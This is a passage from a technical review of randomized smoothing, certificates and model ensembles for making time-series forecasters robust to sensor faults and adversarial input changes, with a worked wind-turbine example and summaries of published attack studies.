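| 50 | 82.8% | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| 100 | 79.7% | 71.5% | 63.3% |
| 200 | 48.5% | 41.1% | 33.3% |

Across three detectors and eight datasets, the average radius computed with the published formula ranged from 0.01 to 0.35. A detector could have a large certified share and still perform poorly. On credit-card data, COUTA had a positive radius for 99.9% of inputs after smoothing, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.19 to 0.003.

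Liu and colleagues also attacked the detector COUTA with warped inputs on four datasets, allowing distances of up to 1.0, well beyond the average certified radius. COUTA's F1 score was 0.07 to 0.19 higher with their defence than with an earlier ℓ2-certified one. The conversion to a time-warping radius does not alter the detector's output, so the gain must come from other differences between the two defences, perhaps the use of a median or a denoiser.

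For a forecaster, the time-warping certificate does not bound the Wasserstein distance or cover several future steps. The conversion would work for the certified range of a single predicted number, since it needs only a range that holds throughout an ℓ2 ball. But while a detector should usually give the same answer when an anomaly arrives a little late, a forecast often should change when an event is delayed. If a clock error delays the wind readings by an hour, the power forecast should stay the same, but if a weather front really arrives an hour late, the forecast should move by an hour too. A guarantee for the second case would have to compare the new forecast with a delayed copy of the old one. The definition of Yoon and colleagues allows this comparison, but the time-warping certificate does not provide such a guarantee.

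## Combining several fixed models

Unlike smoothing, an ensemble adds no noise to the input, so its members only have to handle the kind of input they were trained on. A forecast from five models takes five queries, instead of the dozens or thousands that smoothing needs. The turbine operator might get the five models from different suppliers, or from one supplier that trained the same network five times from different random starting values.

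The operator can build an ensemble in four steps.

1. Convert all the forecasts to the same units and the same future hours.
2. Run every candidate model on clean data recorded after its training period, and store its errors.
3. Keep the models whose errors are small and do not rise and fall together.
4. Choose one rule for combining the forecasts, such as the mean, and keep it fixed.

Barrow, Crone and Kourentzes (2010), in *An Evaluation of Neural Network Ensembles and Model Selection*, studied ways of building ensembles for forecasting. On synthetic time series, they compared the mean with the median for combining forecasts, varied the number of neural networks, and picked the networks either at random or by performance. They also compared the ensembles with selecting a single model, and listed when an ensemble is better as an open question.

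How best to weight fixed models depends partly on the sizes of their errors and the correlation between them. Suppose one model's errors have variance 1, another's have variance 4, and both average to zero. If the errors are uncorrelated, the plain mean of the two forecasts has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the first model alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5 or more, the best non-negative weights put everything on the first model.

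To weight the models unequally, the operator has to estimate the weights from past errors, and with little data the estimates partly fit noise. Equal weights avoid this problem and are a sensible default for models of similar quality.

A median of five forecasts tolerates two broken models, and a trimmed mean that drops one forecast at each end tolerates one. With three models, the trimmed mean and the median are the same. The geometric median treats each model's six hourly values as one point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the models' points. This avoids switching between models from hour to hour, which can happen when a separate median is taken for each hour.

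Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine class probabilities using the geometric median. They also retrain the members, so their method is not a wrapper around fixed models. They prefer the geometric median at small certified radii and a mean weighted by each member's certified accuracy at large ones. The code is worth checking before copying the method, because their description of how much computation the method needs refers to averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. That gives a geometric mean, not a geometric median, and with a geometric mean one broken member can rule out a label by giving it a probability near zero.

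### How much averaging removes

Let each of M models have an error with mean zero and variance v, and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains M variances of v and M(M − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the averaged error:

[Mv + M(M − 1)ρv]/M² = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

For M = 5 and v = 1, the variance of the average is 0.36 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.92 at ρ = 0.9. Adding models cannot bring it below ρv. Five models achieve 80% of the possible reduction, whatever the correlation. If all the models have the same average error b, the mean squared error contains an extra b², which averaging does not reduce.

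*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula for image classifiers. In its experiments, combining three to five networks gave most of the improvement, and equal weights performed well.

A second formula holds exactly for every single input, with no assumptions about correlation. If f̄ is the mean of the forecasts f₁ to f_M and y is the true value, then

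(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

The squared error of the mean forecast is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, and the difference equals their spread. Suppose three models forecast 900, 1,000 and 1,100 kW and the turbine produces 1,200. The members' average squared error is 46,667, their spread is 6,667, and the squared error of the mean is 40,000. The best member has a squared error of 10,000.

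### One faulty input, seen by every member

All five of the operator's models read the same wind-speed sensor. Suppose each model's error has variance v = 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ = 0.2. A sensor fault then adds the same time-varying error to every forecast, independent of the ordinary errors and with variance 7. Each model's error variance rises to 8, and the correlation rises to (0.2 + 7)/8 = 0.9. Averaging the five forecasts reduces the variance from 8 to 7.36. This removes 0.64, as much as before the fault, but that is now 8% of the variance instead of 64%.

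The degradation ratio nevertheless rises from 8 for a single model to about 20 for the ensemble. Windmann and colleagues also gave every member the same corrupted history in their tests. On the Beijing data, they found equal reductions in clean and fault-time error, which fits this calculation.

A constant fault leaves the correlation unchanged and acts as a shared bias. Suppose the models forecast 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 kW, and a sensor fault then lowers each forecast by 200 kW. The mean and the median both fall from 1,000 to 800 kW. Changing the weights would not help, because any average with non-negative weights lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, now 780 and 820 kW. The spread between the forecasts is also unchanged, so it can't be used to detect the fault.

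The median protects against a broken model. If the model with the highest forecast fails and returns 0, the mean falls to 796 but the median only to 990.

Real models differ in how much a faulty sensor changes their forecasts, and the ensemble's forecast changes by the average amount. Averaging linear models gives a linear model with their average weights. This can reduce sensitivity to an input, which smoothing cannot do for a linear predictor. If one model wrongly gives a humidity reading a positive weight and another gives it an equal negative weight, the weights cancel and the reading has no effect on the average. But competent models all forecast more power when the wind is stronger. If their forecasts rise by 80, 100 and 120 kW for each extra metre per second of wind, a reading that is 2 metres per second too low still lowers the mean forecast by 200 kW.

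An operator can reduce the number of models that a faulty sensor affects by combining models that use different sensors. If only two of five models read the wind-speed sensor, the median forecast stays within the range of the other three forecasts, however wrong that sensor is. However, a model without wind speed will probably be less accurate on clean data.

### Guarantees for changed inputs

A plain ensemble has no certificate, because nothing limits how sharply its members' outputs change with the input. Horváth and colleagues obtain one by smoothing the whole ensemble. They run every member on each noisy copy of an image, average the members' scores to get a label for that copy, and return the most common label. The average of several fixed models is itself a fixed base predictor, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies without a new proof. The certificate covers changes to the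 test input. A turbine operator could apply the median certificate to the mean of five forecasters in the same way.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ten networks trained on Gaussian noise had an average certified radius 21% larger than one such network. The gains were 7% and 3% for two stronger training methods. In a calculation for one image, going from one classifier to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while giving a single classifier 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%. Extra models helped more because they make the votes more consistent, while extra noisy copies only make the estimate of the same smoothed classifier more precise.

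These networks had mostly been trained on noisy images, unlike an operator's models. Horváth and colleagues also combined classifiers that take denoised images as input, which raised the average certified radius by up to 17% over the best member. Combining networks trained with different methods raised it by up to 5%. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends their variance analysis to such mixtures.

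Smoothing an ensemble requires running every model on every noisy copy of the input. To reduce the number of runs, Horváth and colleagues stop evaluating a noisy copy if the first K models agree on its label. With K = 2 and ten networks, certification ran 3.25 times faster and kept 81% of the gain in radius. The guarantee still holds because the stopping rule is a fixed function of the noisy input. A forecasting ensemble could likewise stop when its first two members differ by less than 20 kW.

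Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, explain when an ensemble of classifiers is robust. Let m be the weighted average lead of the correct label over a rival label, G the length of that lead's gradient, and β a limit on how fast the members' gradients can change. No input change of size below r can make the rival win if

G ≤ m/r − βr.

If G exceeds m/r + βr, some input change of size r will change the ensemble's prediction. Smoothing the members' scores gives the limit β = 2/σ². To resist such changes, the ensemble then needs large leads and members whose gradients partly cancel because they point in different directions.

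The cancellation follows the variance formula. If M gradients have the same length and the cosine of the angle between each pair is c, the length of their average is √(c + (1 − c)/M) times the length of each gradient. For five models, this factor is 0.6 at c = 0.2 and 0.96 at c = 0.9. The same calculation applies to forecasters. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) notes that equal weights over a few models cannot guarantee cancellation, and chooses the weights to produce it.

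Existing models seem to offer little of this diversity. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues certified 21.9% of images with one network and 24.2% with the average of three. Retraining the networks to have different gradients and larger confidence margins raised the figure to 30.3%.

One can also certify each member separately and combine the results, but only some combination rules give valid certificates. Mangal et al. (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found that a popular method, the cascade, gives false certificates. A cascade queries certified classifiers in order and returns the first certified answer. Suppose the first classifier answers "cat" with a certificate at the original image. At a slightly changed image it still answers "cat", but the image may be too close to a boundary for the classifier to certify that answer. The cascade then queries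 the second classifier, which may return a certified "dog".

Means and medians of forecasts do not have this problem. If every member has a certified range for the same radius, the mean must stay between the mean of the lower ends and the mean of the upper ends, and the median must stay between the corresponding medians. With five members, the median's range is finite even if two have no certificate. As with a forecast of several hours, the operator should divide the permitted chance of error among the certificates.

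### A guarantee about training data

Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, mainly address changes to the training data. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns data into a number between 0 and 1, and bounds the average squared change in the result after averaging over randomly altered versions of the data. One example is bagging, which trains models on random subsets of the records and averages their outputs. If each subset includes a given record with probability p, then deleting one of n records at random changes the bagged output by an average squared amount of at most

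(1/(4(n − 1))) · p/(1 − p).

For 1,001 records and p = ½, the typical change is at most 1.6% of the output range. This bound does not cover sensor faults in future inputs. It also assumes an average over all possible subsets, so combining five finished models does not guarantee it.

The result for added noise can apply to test inputs, because the data in the theorem may be any input to a fixed procedure. Suppose a smoothed forecaster for a 2,000 kW turbine reads 96 values, and a fault changes one of them, chosen at random, by at most σ. The root-mean-square change in the forecast is then at most about 134 kW. A worst-case guarantee for the same size of fault would have to allow a change of up to 766 kW. But the 134 kW bound averages over which reading fails, so a forecaster that relies heavily on the latest reading could change its forecast by much more when that reading is wrong.

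### What happens when the data really change

Ensembles have a reputation for handling data unlike their training data well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this reflects more than their better overall accuracy, using 137 existing classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Across single networks, accuracy on the original test set closely predicts accuracy on a shifted one, so an ensemble has an extra benefit only if its accuracy on the shifted set is higher than that of single networks with the same original accuracy.

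They trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and averaged the outputs of four copies at a time. The shifted test sets included ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs gathered by the original procedure, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but images from another source. The ensembles were more accurate than their members but followed the same trend as single networks, with trend-line coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed different designs did no better.

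A single larger network could closely match an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) as one wider network, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. The two also tended to improve on the same images. The ensemble's members disagreed more on shifted images, but hardly more than on ordinary images about which the individual networks were equally unsure, so disagreement added little as a sign of shift.

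The operator cannot train a larger network, so an ensemble may still be the easiest way to improve forecasts. Abe and colleagues recommend ensembles for reliably improving accuracy on both clean and shifted data. But if an ensemble barely improves on its members on clean data, their results give no reason to expect a larger improvement after a shift. All their evidence comes from neural networks that classify images, and they warn that it may not extend to ensembles of decision trees.

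### Weights chosen for a changed world

Abe and colleagues gave every member the same weight. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) instead choose weights that limit the damage when some classes become more common. This is a process shift because the mix of true answers changes. The method leaves the models fixed, but it needs their class probabilities and labelled examples.

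Let r_j be the ensemble's average Brier score on class j, and let τ be an acceptable overall error, set somewhat above what the ensemble achieves on the original mix. The fragility κ is the smallest number for which

error on mix q ≤ τ + κ · D(q, q₀)

holds for every possible mix q. Here q₀ is the original mix and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The method finds weights with low fragility by repeating three steps.

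1. Calculate r_j for each class with the current weights, and from these calculate κ.
2. Find the most damaging mix, which multiplies the original share of class j by e^(r_j/κ) and rescales the shares to add up to 1.
3. Choose new weights that reduce the error on that mix without moving far from the current ones.

Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models of about 4 to 24 billion parameters. They tested the weights on SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five levels of sentiment, and TREC, which sorts questions into six types. To simulate a shift, they increased the share of the class the models found hardest until it made up the whole test set. The table compares their method with equal weights, with weights that minimize the average loss, and with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-off classes. The last row shows a single model from the ensemble.

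| Accuracy | SST-5, no shift | SST-5, hardest class only | TREC, no shift | TREC, hardest class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.1% | 25.1% | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| Minimum average loss | 52.9% | 28.3% | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| Group DRO | 50.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% | 69.9% |
| Robust satisficing | 48.0% | 36.3% | 77.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b alone | 48.8% | 35.2% | 70.6% | 70.0% |

On SST-5, the method scores 4.9 percentage points lower than minimizing the average loss when there is no shift, but 8.0 points higher under the most severe shift. It does better only when the shift is fairly large. The ensemble barely improves on GPT-OSS-20b alone on SST-5, so most of the gain there comes from favouring a stable member. Combining models clearly helps on TREC, where the ensemble beats GPT-OSS-20b by 7 points without a shift and by 2 with one.

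The simulated shift suits the method because it moves towards the classes with the highest error, which the weights are meant to protect. Cetinkaya and colleagues also set τ for each dataset to the highest value their calculation could handle, but left the competing methods at their published settings.

Gains were smaller under natural shifts. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, accuracy for the worst-off demographic group was 59.7%, compared with 56.8% for minimizing the average loss and 58.6% for the best single model. For HuffPost headlines, the weights were fitted to articles from 2012–2015 and tested on articles from 2016–2018. Accuracy in the worst year was 77.2%, compared with 76.8% and 76.9% for the same two baselines.

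The choice of members mattered too. Using random subsets of two to seven models lowered the average accuracy on TREC from 74.1% to 70.5%, while adding three weak models or four near copies of the best one made no difference. Another test required the models to find a letter hidden in a long sequence. When the weights were fitted with the letter at the end and tested with it in the middle, the advantage over minimizing the average loss was 6.6 points. But for this test Cetinkaya and colleagues had replaced one of the usual eight models because it handled the task well by itself, and an operator would have used that model alone.

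The method could extend to forecasting, because the squared error of a weighted forecast has the same form as the Brier score. Low, medium and high wind could replace the classes, and the weights would guard against a year with an unusual share of calm days. They would not help if the owner reconfigured the turbine to produce less power from the same wind, because every model would then forecast too much power, and so would any weighted average of them.

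## Tests of smoothed forecasters under deliberate attack

A certificate gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do with input changes within its radius. The damage measured in a test attack is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a better attacker might do more.

The main evidence on smoothed forecasters comes from three studies. Yoon and colleagues attacked forecasts of single series, *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* covers attacks on groups of series, and Schumann and colleagues attacked predictions of vehicle paths. In all three, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients.

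### Attacking a predictor that adds noise

An attack searches for the input change δ that does the most harm within a size limit. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes the input slightly in the direction that most increases the error, scales the total change back if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. Against a smoothed forecaster, the search has to use the smoothed prediction g, not the base predictor f. For a true value y, the gradient of the squared error is

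∇(g(x + δ) − y)² = 2(g(x + δ) − y) · E[∇f(x + δ + ε)].

A fair test therefore works as follows.

1. Draw new noise vectors, add each to the attacked input, and run f on the results.
2. Average the outputs to estimate g, average the gradients, and put both into the formula.
3. Update δ and scale it back to the size limit.
4. Repeat the search from several starting points, including the best attack on f alone.
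5. Keep the most harmful δ and measure its error again with fresh noise, using the wrapper exactly as the operator would run it.

The attacker should average the noisy outputs before squaring the error. The average of the squared errors also includes the outputs' variance, so an attack that maximizes it may spread the outputs out without moving the smoothed forecast.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu et al. showed how to compute gradients through an average of randomly sampled forecasts. The same approach works when part of the randomness comes from smoothing.

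An attack tuned to the base predictor can make smoothing appear much more protective than it is. Suppose the earlier predictor f(x) = 2x + sin(10x) is smoothed with σ = 0.3, and an attacker at x = 0 can change the input by up to 0.5 to raise the forecast. The best attack on f adds 0.18 to the input, which moves it near the top of a wave and raises the forecast by 1.33. Smoothing removes nearly all of the wave, so the same change raises the smoothed forecast by only 0.37, and the damage appears to fall by 73%. But an attacker who targets the smoothed forecast would use the full 0.5 and raise it by 0.99, so smoothing actually reduces the worst-case damage by only 26%.

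Real forecasters show a similar effect. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* compares two attacks on a model that forecasts ten series together. One was computed on a different model that forecasts one series at a time, and it raised the loss from 0.288 to 0.322. The other was computed on the target model itself and raised the loss to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

Readers can often use published results to check whether the search for a damaging input missed the worst case. It did if the reported error falls as the size limit rises, or drops below the clean error, because a larger limit still permits every smaller change, including no change.

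### Single series

Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a standard forecaster in 2022, on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and M4-Daily, a collection of daily series from a forecasting competition. The attacker tried to shift the forecast for either the first or the last future step. They measured attack size as the ℓ2 norm of the relative changes to the readings, so an attack of size 1.0 could double a single reading. The smoothing noise was also relative, with σ = 0.1 on electricity and 0.5 on the other three datasets.

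The tests compared smoothing with randomized training at a noise level of 0.1, and with a combination of the two. The table gives the total absolute error for the last step as a share of the sum of the true values, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and attack size | No defence | Smoothing | Randomized training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, no attack | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
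| Exchange rates, 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| M4-Daily, no attack | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| M4-Daily, 1.0 | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Traffic, no attack | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic, 1.0 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity, 1.0 | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

Where σ was 0.5, smoothing alone gave a statistically significant improvement in 37 of 42 tests, which covered both target steps and seven attack sizes from 0.2 to 1.4. The five exceptions were all at attack sizes of 0.6 or less. But the improvement never exceeded 17%, and attacked forecasts remained far worse than clean ones. On the electricity data, where σ was smaller, smoothing gave no significant improvement at any attack size.

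On the three datasets with σ = 0.5, smoothing raised the clean error for both target steps. For the first step, the clean error rose by a third on traffic, from 0.146 to 0.196, and nearly doubled on exchange rates, from 0.008 to 0.015. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of accuracy at small attack sizes as slight.

Whether smoothing is worth the added clean error depends on how often attacks occur. For the last step on traffic, smoothing adds 0.046 to the clean error and removes 0.046 under an attack of size 1.0, so it lowers the average error only if more than half of forecasts are under attack. On M4-Daily it adds 0.003 and removes 0.049, so it lowers the average error if more than about 6% of forecasts are under attack.

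Randomized training had lower error than smoothing in 36 of the same 42 tests and in all 14 attacks on electricity. Smoothing did better in the other six tests, all with attacks of size 1.0 or more. On M4-Daily at size 1.4, randomized training increased the error for the last step from 0.442 to 0.493, while smoothing reduced it to 0.392.

Adding smoothing to a model with randomized training gave a significant further gain on the first three datasets at every attack size from 1.0 up. At smaller sizes, it mostly made little difference or did harm. Only the results in the smoothing column apply to an operator who cannot retrain the model.

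Judging by its description of the method, this study meets the condition for a fair test. Yoon and colleagues drew 100 sample paths from each smoothed model both to compute the attack and to make the forecast. They also tried several target values for the attacked forecast and reported the largest error. The smoothed models' errors rise with attack size almost everywhere, as they should.

### One corrupted new reading

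Yoon and colleagues also tested future smoothing, their algorithm for updating a forecast when a new reading arrives. They multiplied the new reading by a fixed factor and measured the relative change in the remaining forecasts. The table gives this change without and with future smoothing.

| Dataset and σ | Reading divided by 10 | Correct reading | Reading multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, 1.0 | 0.160 → 0.093 | 0.003 → 0.024 | 0.391 → 0.347 |
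| M4-Daily, 1.0 | 0.272 → 0.173 | 0.007 → 0.037 | 0.723 → 0.681 |
| Electricity, 0.5 | 0.065 → 0.078 | 0.017 → 0.044 | 0.435 → 0.379 |

The reductions on traffic were only about 2% with σ = 0.1. Randomized training without smoothing kept the forecasts more consistent than future smoothing did in all nine cases in the table. For example, the change on exchange rates was 0.190 when a reading was ten times too high.

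The corruption is the same for every model, so there is no need to choose which predictor to attack. However, these figures measure only consistency, not whether the updated forecasts were more accurate.

### Attacks through other series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tests attacks on DeepVAR, a model that forecasts ten series together. On three datasets, the attacker tries to shift the forecast for one series by changing the histories of up to nine others. On the traffic dataset, the attacker targets two series and can change the histories of up to eight others. The attacker can change each reading by up to half the largest value in the recorded history.

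The study compares three defences: randomized training with a relative noise level of 0.1, randomized training combined with smoothing at the same level, and adversarial training against an attack generator that is trained alongside the forecaster. The results show what smoothing adds to randomized training, but not how it affects a model trained only on clean data, because the study did not test that case.

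The table gives the average quantile loss, which penalizes errors across the whole forecast distribution. Each cell shows the loss without an attack, then the loss under the heaviest attack, which changes every non-target series (eight on traffic, nine on the other datasets).

| Dataset | No defence | Randomized training | Randomized training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
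| Traffic | 0.228 → 0.464 | 0.157 → 0.406 | 0.153 → 0.424 | 0.184 → 0.197 |
| Electricity | 0.285 → 0.828 | 0.229 → 0.841 | 0.218 → 0.833 | 0.215 → 0.750 |
| Taxi rides | 1.21 → 2.56 | 1.21 → 2.55 | 1.26 → 2.54 | 1.04 → 2.24 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.165 → 0.628 | 0.087 → 0.436 | 0.080 → 0.445 | 0.233 → 0.219 |

Smoothing gave almost no benefit here. A second attack in the study chooses the altered series at random from a learned distribution. Across both attacks, all four datasets and five limits on the number of altered series, smoothing lowered the loss in 24 of 40 comparisons, raised it in 15 and left it the same in one. Many of the differences are tiny compared with the variation in the results, which is about ±0.3 to 0.4 for the heaviest attack on the electricity dataset.

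The noise may have been too small for attacks this large. With σ = 0.3 on electricity, smoothing cut the loss under the heaviest attack to 0.734, slightly below the loss with adversarial training. Randomized training alone at that level gave 0.795. Without an attack, however, the smoothed model's loss rose to 0.305, higher than with no defence.

Adversarial training gave the lowest loss on all four datasets in the table, but it was not the best for every model or measure. On the electricity dataset under the heaviest attack, the average percentage error of the mean forecast was 125% with adversarial training and 101% with no defence. The researchers also tested Informer, a forecaster that returns a single number for each step, on the traffic dataset. For a 24-hour forecast under the heaviest attack, its mean squared error was 1.31 with no defence, 0.83 with randomized training, 0.81 with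 smoothing added and 2.18 with adversarial training.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* does not report whether the attacks on the smoothed model targeted its averaged output. Some results also fail the simple check that an attack should raise the loss. For example, the adversarially trained model for Wikipedia had a lower loss under the heaviest attack than under none. Stronger attacks could therefore change the ranking of the defences.

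### Predicted vehicle paths

Schumann and colleagues published the most recent of the three studies in March 2026. The models are again Trajectron++ and ADAPT. The attacker is a driver whose recorded movements mislead another car's software. The attack alters past controls such as acceleration, so that a car could still drive the false path. The change is limited to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

For each model, they found one setting that reduced the error under every attack on both datasets. For Trajectron++ this was noise on the positions, and for ADAPT it was noise on the controls, both with σ = 0.25. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths, without and with this smoothing.

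| Model and data | Attack up to 0.25 m | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, driving simulator | 0.663 → 0.637 | 0.844 → 0.833 | 2.057 → 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 4.989 → 1.405 | 5.562 → 1.610 | 6.335 → 2.708 |
| ADAPT, driving simulator | 1.867 → 1.509 | 2.262 → 1.558 | 2.952 → 1.428 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.655 → 0.541 | 0.654 → 0.552 | 0.747 → 0.569 |

These are the largest reported gains from smoothing around an unchanged forecaster. On roundabouts, smoothing cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 57% to 72% but tripled its error on clean data. In the simulator, the same setting cut the error under attack by at most 4%. Smoothing improved ADAPT's performance under attack on both datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean data.

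Other settings often made forecasts worse. Across all noise levels and both ways of adding noise, smoothing an unchanged model reduced the error in only 37 of 72 attack tests. Position noise more than doubled ADAPT's error on roundabouts in every test. Under the smallest attack, control noise with σ = 1 raised Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts from 4.989 to 10.604 metres.

An operator could have avoided these failures without running any attacks, because for each model and dataset, the smoothing setting with the lowest error on clean inputs was also the one that worked under attack.

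On roundabouts, the researchers also trained both models with noise before smoothing them. With control noise of 0.25, this cut Trajectron++'s error under the largest attack to 1.104 metres, compared with 2.708 metres for the best smoothed model trained without noise. For ADAPT, the same training raised the error from 0.569 to 0.685 metres. The researchers did not test the noise-trained models without smoothing, so the effect of the training cannot be separated from the effect of smoothing.

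The large gains in the table may shrink against an attacker who accounts for the smoothing. Schumann and colleagues do not report whether they computed the attack through the average over the noisy copies, and some of their results suggest that they did not, or that the search worked poorly. When they smoothed ADAPT in the simulator with position noise of σ = 1, its error was 6.576 metres without an attack and fell to 6.210, 5.996 and 5.716 as the attack limit rose. An effective attack would not have lowered the error, because leaving the input unchanged would have kept it at 6.576. The unsmoothed models' errors rose with the limit in almost every case.

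### Comparing a certificate with an attack

A tester can also show a benefit without attacking the smoothed predictor. *TrajRS* compares the share of cases in which a smoothed pedestrian model has a certificate with the share in which the original model withstands an attack. The certificate holds against every attack of the stated size, and a weak attack only makes the original model look more robust than it is, so a weak attack cannot bias the comparison in favour of smoothing.

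*TrajRS* tested existing models on 500 cases from each dataset, with 10,000 noisy copies per case. It counts a prediction as safe if the best of 20 predicted paths stays within an average of 2 metres of the true path, or 50 pixels for the dataset that records positions in pixels. Where the study compares them, the share of predictions certified as safe for the smoothed models is higher than the share that stayed safe for the original models under attack, until the radius nears the largest that the noise and the number of copies can certify. With σ = 1 metre, that limit is about 3.2 metres in total across all the recorded coordinates.

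The effect on clean accuracy again depended on the model. On the dataset measured in metres, smoothing with σ = 1 lowered Trajectron++'s average error from 0.29 to 0.26 metres but raised MemoNet's from 0.21 to 0.59. These errors count only the predicted path closest to the true one.

The certificate guarantees only that at least half the noisy copies still produce a set of predictions containing a safe path. The smoothed predictor groups the paths from all the copies into 20 clusters and returns a representative of each, but the certificate does not guarantee that at least one of those 20 paths is safe.

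## Checking whether a real fault falls inside the guarantee

To find out whether a certificate covers a sensor fault, the operator has to express the fault as an ℓ2 norm and compare it with the certified radius. This check is needed because nobody sets the size of a fault in advance, as testers do with an attack.

### A constant offset, step by step

Suppose the turbine's wind-speed sensor reads too low by 0.75 of the channel's standard deviation throughout the 96-hour history. An offset of this size is the strongest drift fault in the benchmark of Windmann and colleagues. The operator uses the median certificate with 1,000 queries and accepts a 0.001 chance of error at each end of the range.

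1. Write the fault as a change δ to the scaled input. It is −0.75 for each of the 96 wind readings and 0 for every other value.
2. Calculate its norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(96 × 0.75²) = 0.75√96 ≈ 7.35.
3. Find the highest percentile that the sample can bound. No bound can lie above the largest output, which falls short of the true p-th percentile with probability p^1000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931.
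4. Convert the percentile to a radius. The certificate uses percentile Φ(R/σ), so R can be at most σΦ⁻¹(0.9931) ≈ 2.46σ.
5. Find the noise level that reaches the fault. Setting 2.46σ equal to 7.35 gives σ ≈ 2.98.

The scaled channel has a standard deviation of 1, so the noise would be three times as large as the signal's spread. The four-day average wind would still be visible, with a random error of about 0.3, but the noise would hide the hourly values.

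More queries help only slowly.

| Queries | Largest radius | σ needed for the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.98 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.30 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.69 |

Certifying a radius as large as the offset with σ = 1 would take about 70 trillion queries. For comparison, *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 queries each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* replaces most of these queries with a second network that predicts the smoothed class probabilities, and calibrates it once by conformal prediction. As with other conformal guarantees, a sensor fault can invalidate that calibration.

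Even a certificate whose radius covers the fault may be too loose to be useful. If a forecaster repeats the latest reading, the offset moves its forecast by 0.75. But a radius of 7.35 also covers a spike of 7.35 on that one reading, so the certificate has to allow for the forecast moving by 7.35. With σ = 3 and 1,000 queries, the calculated range would typically be about ±9.6.

Coverage also ends if a fault lasts too long. With σ = 1 and 1,000 queries, the certificate covers the first ten hours of the offset. With σ = 0.5 it covers two hours, and with σ = 0.1 it does not cover even one hour.

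### Other faults, and smaller ones

The same arithmetic works for the other faults in the benchmark. The table shows the results for their strongest settings on the turbine data, with 1,000 queries. The figures marked "about" assume a typical channel whose readings are unrelated to one another. A frozen or missing stretch of a slowly changing channel would have a smaller norm.

| Fault | ℓ2 norm | σ needed |
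|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.75 on one channel | 7.35 | 3.0 |
| One channel shrunk to a quarter of its size | about 7.3 | 3.0 |
| One spike of 7.5 on one channel | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Random noise of standard deviation 1 on one channel | about 9.8 | 4.0 |
| One channel frozen after its first reading | about 13.8 | 5.6 |
| Offset of 0.75 on 33 channels | 42.2 | 17 |
| Half the history missing on all 65 channels | about 79 | 32 |

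Windmann and colleagues draw the severity of each fault at random, from zero up to these settings, and mild faults affect fewer channels. With faults drawn this way, only about 3% of the offsets on the turbine data have a norm small enough that a certificate with σ = 0.1 could cover them. The share is 9% with σ = 0.5 and 15% with σ = 1.

Windmann and colleagues chose deliberately severe settings, and real faults vary widely. The aerospace studies they draw on report constant biases of 1.2% to 60% of a sensor's nominal value. If the wind averages 8 metres per second with a standard deviation of 4, a 1.2% bias lasting 96 hours has a norm of 0.24, which the guarantee can just cover with σ = 0.1. A 60% bias over the same period has a norm of 11.8, which is far too large. Faults can also affect several channels at once, as on a buoy they cite where low battery voltage disturbed every temperature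 sensor of one type.

### Why slow changes get through

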